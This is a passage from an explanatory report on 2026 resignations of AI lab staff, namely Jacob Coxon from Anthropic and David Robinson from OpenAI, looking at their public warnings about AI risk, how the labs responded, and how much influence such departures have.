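The letter may have contributed to some of this, but the Hugging Face breach is a likely cause of both the letter and the pause. Anthropic had also said in June, before the letter or the pause, that the world should have the option to slow AI down.

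### Staff who leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a post on X accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

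Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, not on safety. His departure did not directly weaken Anthropic's safety team, and someone with fewer doubts could presumably do his old job. If his leaving made AI safer, it did so by influencing the people who read his post.

According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, the post also challenges the argument that if one researcher doesn't do the work, someone else will. Coxon asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Each researcher may be right about being replaceable, but if they all reason this way, they won't use the influence they would have as a group.

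People who doubt that insiders can warn the public point out that labs give the most important information to senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that the public needs clear evidence. Coxon was fairly junior and revealed no secret document, but he still reached an enormous audience.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thinks this resignation differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026) attributes this figure to Anthropic, but it was Hubinger's personal estimate.

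*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the labs' chief executives increased it further. The surge was therefore not all due to Coxon.

David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public in early October, worked much more directly on safety. He led the work on the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's new models. According to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

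OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices and may pause training or delay a model when safety requires it, according to Arab48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026). It had recently done both before Robinson criticized it publicly, so the criticism can't have caused either.

OpenAI loses little if it finds someone equally good to write the reports, and may gain if Robinson's essay makes its leaders listen to that person. But the essay may put off the most careful candidates. The next-best candidate would then be worse, as if candidates had organised a boycott.
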